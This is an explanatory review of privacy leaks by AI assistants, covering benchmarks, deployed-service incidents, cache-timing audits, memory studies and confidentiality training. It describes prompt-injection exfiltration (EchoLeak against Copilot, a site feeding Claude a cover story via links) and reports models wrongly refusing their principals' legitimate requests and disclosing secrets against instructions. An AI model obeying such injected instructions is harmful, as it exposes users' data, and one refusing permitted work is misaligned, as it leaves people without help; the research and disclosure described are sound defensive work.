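An agent negotiating for someone can fail by helping the person it is talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, which measures loyalty to the *principal*, the person the agent represents. Li and Shi held back 25 of its 75 multi-turn items until training experiments had ended. In one item, a woman is asking $15,000 for her car but would accept $12,000, and she tells her agent not to reveal her minimum or how keen she is to sell.

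PrincipalBench tests several ways an agent can fail its principal, the person it represents. If the agent is selling something for her and tells a buyer that she'd go as low as $12,000, it leaks a fact. If it accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to walk away, it gives in without necessarily revealing anything. If it says that she "just wants this done", it weakens her position without mentioning a number. The benchmark also tests for leaks in documents that the agent drafts and for breaches of a third party's confidence, such as naming the witnesses to an incident. It includes cooperative requests from the principal herself, so that an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

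A *leak probe* searches the transcript for each withheld fact and listed rephrasings of it. Two judge models assess the conversation for leaks, concessions and needless refusals.

Of 13 models, nine failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5 mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5 27B in 75%. The last three failed mostly by wrongly refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of runs. They disclosed something in 3%. The nine better models wrongly refused in 14% of runs and disclosed something in 12%.

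Li and Shi tried prompts, several kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found nothing that made both leaks and needless refusals rare. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit, but their training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and most of their statistics rest on 36 items. GLM-5.3's results in Muses-Bench suggest that a strong model can do well on both when its permissions are a simple list of names. Negotiation is harder, because an agent can reveal a seller's eagerness without stating any fact on a list. The counterparties were also language models, and a skilled human negotiator would probably get more information out of the same agents.

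### Stated rules and unstated norms

The benchmarks give the model different amounts of information about who may know what. Without its note, MuPPET gives none, so the model has to infer the norm from the situation. Muses-Bench names the authorised users, and GateMem supplies access rules that change during the episode.

MuPPET provides the cleanest comparison because it tests conversations with and without a note naming the people to exclude. Group leakage was lower with the note, at 23% instead of 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27% instead of 49% for GPT-5.5, although the two conditions used different numbers of conversations. The note made hardly any difference for the small models. Strong models seem to use stated rules, but they still broke them in about a quarter of group replies. A strict general instruction to put privacy first cut leakage in conversations without a note to 9% for both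 Gemini and GPT-5.5. It also lowered their shares of useful answers, from 75% and 82% respectively, to 66%.

OpenAI's models have erred in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld too much when a prompt declared the resource restricted, as did GPT-5 in PrincipalBench. GPT-5.5 disclosed too much in MuPPET, where no label marked a colleague's health as sensitive. These are different releases tested on different tasks, but the results are consistent with models that react strongly to explicit signs of secrecy and are worse at recognizing sensitive information without them.

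Better rules won't fully solve this, because somebody has to specify which colleagues may know which facts. Ten private facts and 20 colleagues require 200 decisions. Hanna is unlikely to make them all before asking an assistant to move her meetings, and some would be wrong by the following week.

### Losing track of who knows what

To find out why models leak, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them four kinds of question about 200 of the MuPPET conversations. In terms of the office example, the questions were roughly:

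1. Who is in this chat?
2. Which of them already know about Hanna's appointment?
3. May Joel be told?
4. May the assistant tell the whole group?

The cause of each leak was taken to be the simplest question about the same conversation that the model also got wrong. The Llama models mostly failed at the first step because they couldn't reliably say who was present. Larger Qwen models made fewer of these mistakes, and more of their leaks coincided with wrong judgements about what a particular person may learn. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, most leaks coincided with a wrong judgement about the whole group or with no wrong answer.

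This method favours simple explanations. If a model forgets one name in a list of participants, the method attributes its leak to poor tracking, even if the model would have mentioned Hanna's hospital visit anyway. The method is more convincing when a model answers every question correctly and still leaks. In those cases the model knew who was present and that the group shouldn't be told, but it disclosed the secret anyway, much as ChatGPT did in ConfAIde's stories.

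Two experiments varied how much models had to keep track of. As a side effect, Li and Shi's loyalty prompt led agents to mistake their own principal for the adversary and refuse her requests in 9 of 12 test conversations. A one-line tag on each message, identifying the reader as the principal or a third party, reduced this to 3 of 12. Yang and colleagues had models schedule meetings by talking either to all participants or to one organiser, with the same calendars available. Success was 15 to 32 percentage points higher when only the organiser spoke. This shows how much worse models perform when they have to follow several people at once, although scheduling doesn't test secrecy.

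Software can do part of this work. It can usually identify who is in a chat, and it can record who was there when somebody shared a fact. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) uses that record to decide which memories may enter the context. But these records wouldn't show that Hanna mentioned the appointment to Joel over lunch, or that she'd rather he didn't bring it up in front of a client.

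## Incidents and measurements in deployed services

In the benchmarks, researchers assemble the context and decide who receives the answer, so a leak is nearly always due to a model error. A deployed assistant also depends on servers that keep users' data separate, tools that connect to external systems, and features for sharing conversations. Most publicly documented leaks began in one of these, and several involved no model error.

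### Servers that mixed up their users

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of another user's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. The library kept a pool of connections to the cache and reused each one for many requests. Each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for answers.

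Suppose the server requested Hanna's data and cancelled the request before collecting the answer. Her data stayed in the queue, and the server could pick it up when it reused the connection for Joel. Usually the data was of the wrong type and Joel got an error, but if the type matched, the server treated Hanna's data as his. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI had made a change that accidentally caused many more cancellations.

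A bug in a library used by ChatGPT may have shown the first message of a new conversation in another user's chat history. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes that extremely few people's data was actually seen, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours. The company took ChatGPT offline, patched the library, and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. It also combined several sets of records to identify and notify the people affected.

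The security researcher Sandeep Hodkasia found a simpler flaw in Meta AI. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Meta's servers gave every prompt and answer an ID, and a logged-in user who changed the ID in a request received someone else's prompt and answer. The servers apparently didn't check whether the message belonged to the user requesting it. Meta has fixed the bug. A confidentiality instruction would not have prevented either incident, because the text reached the wrong person without passing through a model again.

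### Tools that carried data out

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes the flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider with no account at the company could exploit it by sending an employee one email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email as background for an answer, the instructions could make it put data from its context into an outgoing web request. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect such instructions and a filter to remove suspicious links, but the attack got past both.

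The security firm Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. It also said that attackers had accessed no sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done to Copilot's business customers before the patch, but nobody has identified a victim.

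The programmer Simon Willison had seen the same pattern in a dozen other products, and he calls it the "lethal trifecta" (Willison, 2025). A system with this pattern has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack, and the last is often the easiest to restrict with ordinary software.

Anthropic had restricted Claude's browsing tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page Claude had already opened. Claude couldn't open an address it had composed itself, so an attacker couldn't simply ask it to add the user's name to a link. In July 2026, Paul exploited the third kind of permitted address. Someone who runs a website controls its links, and could use them to lead Claude to reveal information through the links it chose, which the site's server recorded.

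Paul's first, crude instructions failed because Claude found them suspicious. A more plausible cover story worked, and nothing in the conversation showed the user what had happened. The site displayed the story only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to notice. The evidence is Paul's server log, which contains only Paul's data. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally, and that it fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched. The fix also works against more convincing cover stories because it doesn't depend on Claude recognizing them as false.

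Claude had leaked in similar ways before. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in and instructions hidden behind it, which gave an attacker access to conversation history and memory. By the time Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw and was still working on the other parts. In 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* recounts that Anthropic first rejected the report as a matter of "model safety", which its programme for security flaws didn't cover. After public discussion, it accepted the report as a valid security issue on 30 October. Anthropic's first response treated the leak as bad judgement by the model, and its second as a flaw in the product.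 A company that sees only bad judgement will probably try to train the model better and leave the upload route open.

A tool can also send user data out without an attacker. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant, was copying customers' entire code repositories to storage controlled by its maker, SpaceXAI. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that this was apparently far more than the assistant needed to answer customers' requests. SpaceXAI said it would delete the data. Developers whose code contained passwords or access keys may still have to replace them, since it's unclear who could read the copies before they were deleted.

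### Share links that strangers could find

In October 2026, reports described leaks of users' secrets from Muse, Meta's personal agent. The leaks came from the web addresses of its share links, although the reports can give the impression that the agent itself disclosed the secrets. When a user shared a conversation, Muse created a page that anyone with the link could open without signing in. Such links are fairly safe as long as nobody can guess or look up the address. Each Muse address contained a long random string that was practically impossible to guess, but people could easily look the address up.

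TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that Muse's shared links had both a random string and a descriptive title of the conversation in the host name, which is the part of the address before the first single slash. Before opening a page, a browser has to look up the host name in the domain name system (DNS), and some organisations record these lookups in searchable archives. Once somebody had opened a Muse link, its complete address could end up in an archive. Many services put the random string after the slash, where DNS never receives it.

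Researchers at the security firm Claroc found thousands of shared Muse chat pages with one query. The pages included loan applications, bank transactions, corporate revenue documents and a workplace holiday calendar, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reports that the researchers accessed 6,800 conversations, while Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that they found 6,800 addresses. The second version is more likely, since finding an address in an archive doesn't require opening the page.

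Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October. Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reports that Meta has suspended sharing while it considers changes. Claroc then rechecked 40 pages it had previously opened, and all of them returned errors. It found no evidence of malicious use, according to AiSeek's *Meta pauses Muse chat sharing; all 40 pages checked return errors* (2026). However, the archived addresses and conversation titles remain. If Hanna had shared a conversation called "Time off for hospital appointment", anyone searching the archive could still read that title.

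Everyone affected had chosen to share something, but usually with one person or a few. In terms of contextual integrity, the subject and the type of information stayed the same and the recipients changed. Earlier share features had widened the audience more openly. In 2025 Google's search results included conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew its feature, calling it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Grok's share button had no warning that the page could become public. Meta AI published shared chats in a feed inside its own app, where people discussed medical problems and tax evasion under accounts that could identify them. According to Malwarebytes' *Your Meta AI chats might be public, and it’s not a bug*, Meta answered that chats are private unless users share them.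 That was accurate, but many users hadn't understood what the share button did.

According to the short tutorial *A share link is a public URL* (2026), the problem came back in late July 2026, when a Google search turned up shared Claude conversations containing medical records and employee reviews. Companies can ask search engines to leave such pages out of their results. Varonis' *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* points out that this makes a page harder to find but doesn't restrict who can open it, and that web archives kept copies of some pages after search engines had dropped them.

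### Bank balances in a company Slack

The incident that looks most like the benchmarks happened in October 2026. Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, a service that gives each customer a team of agents. His balances and spending then appeared in his company's staff chat on Slack. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to his agents sharing one cloud computer.

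SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises this arrangement, with Bots that share a computer of their own, sign in to the customer's apps and remember conversations. An agent working in Slack can therefore reach what another agent has fetched from the bank. But an agent with access to a bank balance doesn't have to post it, so the model's judgement probably failed too. Separate computers would have prevented the leak whatever the agent decided. Better judgement might also have prevented it, while still letting the agents use the bank data for tasks that needed it. The case resembles a result from AgentSocialBench, in which leakage was highest when one user's specialised agents worked together.

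This is the only incident here in which an assistant appears to have told the wrong people something while doing its work, with no attacker involved. The benchmarks suggest that such mistakes are common. They are probably absent from the news because nobody is in a position to report them. If Hanna's assistant mentions her appointment in an email to a supplier, the supplier may not realise that it is a secret, and Hanna may never reread the email. Security researchers cannot claim a bounty for it either, because no server has malfunctioned.

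### A leak or an invention

Some claims of leaks may not involve leaked data. In September 2026, a claim circulated that Instinct, a startup's personal agent, had shown someone a stranger's financial document. A screenshot can't show whether that happened, because a language model can write a convincing bank statement for a person who doesn't exist, with a name, an address and transactions that add up.

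There are at least four explanations for a document like this, apart from a forged screenshot, and the company's records could distinguish between them.

| Where the document came from | Was it in the context? | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's files | Yes | A stored file whose owner isn't the account that made the request |
| The user's own mailbox, or a public web page | Yes | The tool call that fetched it |
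| The model's training data | No | No such text in the context, but a match in the training data |
| The model's invention | No | No match anywhere |

Only the first is a failure to separate customers. The second could happen if someone had once emailed the document to the wrong address, in which case the assistant would have displayed an existing leak. The third would be a different kind of privacy problem, which stricter separation of accounts wouldn't fix.

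An outsider without the records can narrow down the explanations by checking the document's details. If it shows an eight-digit account number and the bank confirms that the number belongs to the person named, invention is practically ruled out, because a random number would match that person's account about once in 100 million tries. The check doesn't distinguish among the other three explanations. If nobody by that name exists, invention becomes much more likely. Asking the assistant where it got the document is nearly useless, because its answer is also generated text.

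The decisive record for investigating a suspected leak is the context that the program assembled for the answer in question. Companies have a reason not to keep complete contexts, since the log would hold every customer's most sensitive text in one place. A company could instead record an ID, an owner and a fingerprint computed from the text for each item that enters a context. Investigators could then test whether a particular document had been present without being able to read everyone else's. OpenAI's account of the 2023 bug is credible largely because the company had records of this general kind and could work out whose data had been exposed. As one of its fixes, it improved its logging so that it could detect a recurrence and confirm that the fault had stopped.

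### Why incidents don't give a rate

One confirmed case proves that a failure can happen, which is enough reason to fix it. Estimating how often it happens is much harder. The expected number of public reports is

reports = n × p × r,

where n is the number of answers, p the probability that an answer leaks something, and r the probability that someone notices and publishes it. Ten reports from 100 million answers could mean that one answer in 10 million leaks and every leak becomes public. They could equally mean that one in 100,000 leaks and 99% of leaks go unnoticed. The two leak rates differ by a factor of a hundred, and the reports alone can't tell them apart.

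r also differs between kinds of failure. Security researchers found most of the cases above, and they look for flaws that they can demonstrate and a company can repair. Server bugs and outbound tools are therefore probably overrepresented compared with errors of judgement. A company's statement that it has no evidence of malicious use is only as strong as its ability to detect such use. In Paul's demonstration, both the conversation and the website it was about would have looked ordinary to the victim.

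Of these incidents, only the ChatGPT bug has a percentage. The 1.2% is the share of subscribers whose payment details may have been visible during a nine-hour period. It is closer to an upper limit on the share harmed than to an estimate, and it doesn't measure exposure on a normal day. The 6,800 Muse addresses can't be converted to a percentage because nobody outside Meta knows how many conversations people had shared or how many addresses the archives missed.

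### Timing a shared cache

Audits avoid this problem by testing a chosen set of services in the same way. The best examples concern prompt caching, in which a company reuses its computation on recently processed text. In most language models, the internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the company can therefore store the results for those tokens the first time and reuse them the second time, so the second answer starts sooner.

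If all customers share one cache, the delay before the first token can reveal information about other people's prompts. An attacker sends a text and measures the delay. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker doesn't see the other person's answer. Training the model can't prevent this leak, because the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies that offer models to developers. They played both roles, with one account as the victim and another as the attacker. For each timing of a possible cache hit, the victim's account sent 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For a miss, the attacker's account sent letters that nobody had used before. They collected 250 timings of each kind and computed

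D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits that took at most t seconds, and F_miss(t) is the same for misses. Without a shared cache, the two curves differ only by chance. The researchers reported a cache only when a difference as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

An audit in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight of the 17 companies tested. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), at least one model shared its cache among all customers. OpenAI's was an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within each customer organisation. This matched both companies' documentation, which is a good sign that the audit's method works.

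The audit can miss a cache, so the eight companies it found to use caching are a minimum. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from its cache, yet the audit found no difference in timings. DeepSeek's own figures indicated that it kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues informed the companies and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five companies made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

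It is less certain how much an attacker could have learned. The researchers tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong guess ruins every later step because the match has to be exact from the beginning. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating it is fast whether or not anyone else had sent the text. Detection was no better than chance for short prompts and was reliable only from about a thousand tokens.

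Confirming a guess is easier than recovering unknown text. Suppose a clinic's program starts each prompt with the patient's name, followed by a thousand tokens of standard instructions that the attacker knows. Only the right name would produce a match, and the match would cover the whole prompt, so the difference in response time would be large. If the instructions came first, every name would match for the first thousand tokens, and the right one would add only a few more. Gu and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that known templates with gaps for personal details might be more vulnerable.

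An intermediary can undo a company's separation of its customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the audit in November and December 2025 with OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, both directly and through OpenRouter. By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each company, so all its customers look like one organisation to that company. Besides the timings, Fahey used the cached-token counts that some companies report with each answer.

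| Company | Direct, two accounts | Through OpenRouter, two customers | Through OpenRouter, each customer using their own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Answers started after 0.386 seconds instead of 0.428 | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |

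Fireworks shared its cache among all customers in the 2024 audit, so the first column suggests that it now separates them better. OpenAI's 4.8% is below Fahey's own threshold, which required cached tokens in more than half of the tests, but it is still good evidence of sharing because two prompts of thousands of random letters practically never begin alike by chance. For Groq and OpenAI, the timings alone showed no significant difference between OpenRouter's customers, so an attacker would have needed the reported token counts.

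Fahey shows that one OpenRouter customer could tell that another had recently sent a prompt with a particular long beginning. The study covers only one model per company. Fahey also warns that attackers could reconstruct other customers' prompts token by token and credits Gu and colleagues with showing that this is feasible, but Gu and colleagues reported that they couldn't do it.

A reliable repair would require OpenRouter to pass on an identifier for each of its customers, and the companies to keep a separate cache for each identifier. Fahey reported the findings to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after Fahey gave it access. In the meantime, customers who supply their own keys are protected, though they give up some of the convenience and pricing benefits of using OpenRouter.

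## Studies of stored memories and of what users expect

An outsider can't look inside a customer's stored memory, but the customer can obtain much of it, because European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* to study what ChatGPT saves. They used the survey site Prolific to recruit 80 regular users, who requested their ChatGPT histories and donated them. The researchers searched the files for messages to ChatGPT's memory tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

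Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message containing a word such as "remember", "save" or "store". ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request. The 84 requests came from 25 people, however, so more than a third of those with memories had asked for at least one. A word search can miss a request in unusual wording or count the word "remember" in a pasted email as a request, but neither error seems likely to change the overall result.

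GPT-4o classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing specially protected data, such as information on health or religion. Of the 65 people, 91% had personal data in their stored memories and 54% had specially protected data. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human reviewers on only 74 of 100 sampled entries.

OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, so even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, about 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected request.

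The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of entries. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. But the category includes any preference, wish or goal, and 73% of the psychological entries recorded one of these, so many of these entries were probably harmless, such as a taste in music.

A judge model rated 77% of the saved entries as directly stating or paraphrasing what users had written, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see.

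### How far the sample generalises

The volunteers had at least 100 conversations each, nearly three quarters were men, and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. People with something to hide are probably less willing to donate their whole history, which would make the shares of sensitive entries too low. Heavy use may make shares counted per person too high, since each conversation is another chance to save something sensitive.

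A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories in February 2026. A similar word search in several languages found no user request behind 95% of the entries. Since two very different groups gave almost the same result, the finding that ChatGPT saved most entries unprompted is fairly secure, at least for active users who agree to share their data.

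Zaman and Hoque's health figures are less reliable. They report health disclosures in 41% of entries, but they also gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which they define as containing no personal health data. At least 1,600 entries must therefore have received both labels. They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information, but high-risk material made up 3.6% of both memory entries and conversations.

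Both studies describe ChatGPT's older memory system, which kept a list of separate entries. The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 normally saves memories without a request. According to Zaman and Hoque, the files that users can export no longer seem to include memory entries. Researchers may therefore be unable to repeat either study on the current system.

### What users believe and what they do

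Many users don't know that an assistant keeps anything. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (August 2025), some participants thought that memory lasted only within one conversation. Others thought it was part of the model's training data, and many said they didn't understand it. Some opened a new chat to reset the assistant. This removes the earlier turns from the context, but facts from the old chat can come back if persistent memory is on.

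Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American users about times when they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The 179 incidents included disclosures about illness, debts, legal trouble and family conflict, and about matters that privacy laws don't usually list, such as feelings of inadequacy. Some people had shared this information because they needed advice, and others because they were distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

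Some respondents searched through long lists of memories, some deleted things repeatedly or asked the assistant to forget, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Even those who had deleted something wondered whether it was really gone. The survey included only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so it can't measure how common that wish is.

People may accept an assistant with memory even if they worry about what it keeps. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, reports a survey in which 92% of participants were concerned about a system keeping their conversations, and 64% would accept an assistant that listened with consent. At least 56% therefore held both views.

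Being able to delete conversations seems to help make the risk acceptable. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (July 2026) compared controls for chatbots used for emotional support, with about 350 participants. Participants felt less protected by a memory switch than by a button that deletes a conversation, and were less willing to use it. About a third (116 people) said privacy controls, above all deletion, allowed them to be more honest. If a delete button leads people to disclose more, incomplete deletion also puts more of their information at risk.

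### Deleting a chat, deleting a memory and stopping its use

OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT, as it stood in late 2026, describes several controls that a user could easily mistake for one another.

| What the user does | What it removes or stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The conversation | A saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | Its use in later answers | The chat that mentioned the fact, and a log for up to 30 days |
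| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some later references to the fact | Every source of the fact |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information drawn from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Turns off memory altogether | Personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns it on again |
| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | Future access to the app | Chats that already used its content |

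OpenAI also warns that turning off saved memories does not delete what ChatGPT has already remembered. To remove her hospital appointment from ChatGPT, Hanna would have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it and any file that contains it, and then disconnect her calendar. A temporary chat would have avoided the problem, but she would have had to choose one before typing.

Two prototypes try to prevent storage without requiring that foresight. Xu and colleagues built a filter called FENCE, which keeps a whole conversation out of memory if it touches on a category the user has chosen, such as health. In a trial, 15 people found it clearer and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, but each used it for only part of a roughly one-hour session. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite a question before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit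 smoking cannabis" becomes a request for quitting strategies. In a test with 36 questions, reviewers judged nearly all the rewrites more private than the originals and about nine in ten of the answers just as useful.

### A test of deletion

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested whether deletion works, using free accounts with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and the companion app Replika. They told each assistant up to 83 details about two invented people. In some accounts the details came up in ordinary requests, and in others they were in pasted text that contained words like "remember". The researchers then deleted the chats, and in a separate condition the memories too. After 48 hours, they asked for each detail.

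The table shows how often four of the assistants gave the correct detail.

| Assistant | Ordinary requests, only chats deleted | Ordinary requests, everything deleted | Pasted text, only chats deleted | Pasted text, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

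Replika still gave 13.4% and 17.8% of the details after full deletion. ChatGPT's remaining answers included drug use and a history of ulcerative colitis.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion is unreliable in all five products, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Claude's 0.6% may mean nothing, because an assistant with no information about a user can occasionally guess a country or a marital status. For Copilot, the same procedure removed almost nothing in one case and almost everything in the other, which is hard to explain by its design alone but would fit a deletion that was still in progress. ChatGPT could still use much of the information 48 hours after a user had deleted everything. This doesn't show that the data stayed for good, because OpenAI says that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and some of its deadlines are 30 days.

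One possible cause is a leftover copy in another form. *REMORA* points out that a program can delete a record but leave its embedding in the search index.

Users also have trouble finding what to delete. After ordinary requests and with the chats deleted, ChatGPT still revealed 67 of the 83 details in at least one check. Its memory page showed 33 of them, and it listed 26 when asked "What do you remember about me?" Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored details. Some of this hidden memory may have been chat data that the companies had not finished deleting.

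### People who never agreed to be remembered

All these controls belong to the account holder. If Joel asks his assistant how to support Hanna through her treatment, the assistant can store her illness in the memory for Joel's account without her knowing. If she asked the company for everything it held about her, it would have to search other users' stored memories, and an honest answer might reveal that Joel had been discussing her.

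The review by Chen and colleagues of studies published up to September 2026 deals with people who share an assistant and with non-users like Hanna. Relatives who use one account can come across each other's stored information. A non-user can enter the assistant's context through another person's messages or files, or through a microphone in a shared room. The assistant may then infer sensitive facts about them or mistake their speech for the owner's. Researchers have proposed many more remedies for some of these risks than for others, according to the review. The review can't be used to estimate how often people are harmed, because it included only studies that described a risk and excluded 65 papers for lacking a clear one.

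None of the studies of ChatGPT's memory entries reports how many concern someone other than the account holder. Zaman and Hoque told their classifier to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so a parent's question about a child's rash could count as the parent's health data. There is indirect evidence that other people's details are common. Family and close relations are one of the 15 categories that Xu and colleagues derived from their incidents, and in Jarin and colleagues' email test, Gemini sent out the names of family members and a mother's maiden name.

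### Whose expectations define a leak

Joel may be glad he doesn't have to explain Hanna's illness again. Hanna may consider the record itself a breach of confidence. If Joel used a work account, their employer may want to keep staff health information out of the system, or may want to be able to search it.

Xu and colleagues argue that users should set the boundaries of memory, because official lists of sensitive data omit much of what people want forgotten. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job. This approach suits facts about the user, but it also lets a user such as Joel decide what the assistant remembers about someone else, such as Hanna.

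Users' expectations are also an unstable standard. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation would see any later mention as a leak, while someone who had read the documentation might not. Companies can change these expectations too. Zaman and Hoque report that OpenAI has removed some earlier wording about users being in control of memory. If the documentation defined the norm, a company could reclassify a leak as normal behaviour by editing a help page.

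The studies by Dash and colleagues and by Jarin and colleagues avoid this by using legal categories of personal data, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs. But these categories only identify the kind of information an entry holds, not whether storing it was wrong. For example, Dash and colleagues' 28% figure would include a name that the user had asked ChatGPT to save.

Employers also have a claim to control what an assistant remembers, and that control can protect the person the memory is about. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using it, because its agreement on handling health data doesn't cover the feature. A hospital therefore has good reason to forbid nurses from having the assistant remember patients, even if they might find it convenient. This control is harder to defend when an employer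 uses it to find out which employees are looking for another job.

Giving a veto to everyone a user discusses would go too far, since Joel would need Hanna's permission to ask for advice. Xu and colleagues argue that usefulness in one conversation doesn't by itself justify keeping information afterwards, so the assistant could advise Joel without keeping a record of Hanna's illness. Her wishes should arguably count for more when the assistant stores the fact, and most when it is about to tell someone else. If only Joel's expectations mattered, a message he approved telling their manager about Hanna's treatment wouldn't count as a leak.

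## Trials of confidentiality prompts and training

Hanna can delete a memory or use a temporary chat, but the assistant needs to know about her Thursday to rearrange it. Some remedies therefore leave the private material in the context and try to make the model handle it better. Most train the model, and a few change only the text it receives.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

If a developer writes "never reveal the PIN" and a user writes "tell me the PIN", the model can follow only one of them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave such instructions the same priority, and proposed training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI now ranks system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, then tool results such as web pages and emails.

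Guo and colleagues describe the ranking as a narrowing set of permitted answers. B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy source i. Starting with the highest source,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any answer in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model can follow a user's request to answer in French while still protecting the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no answer can both follow that instruction and protect the PIN, so the model ignores the instruction.

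Each training task has a high-priority rule, a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the answer. An attacker model without safety training writes the message, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on whether that model followed the rule. The model being trained then answers several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential. Without these tasks, the average score for handling harmless requests fell from 95% to 83%.

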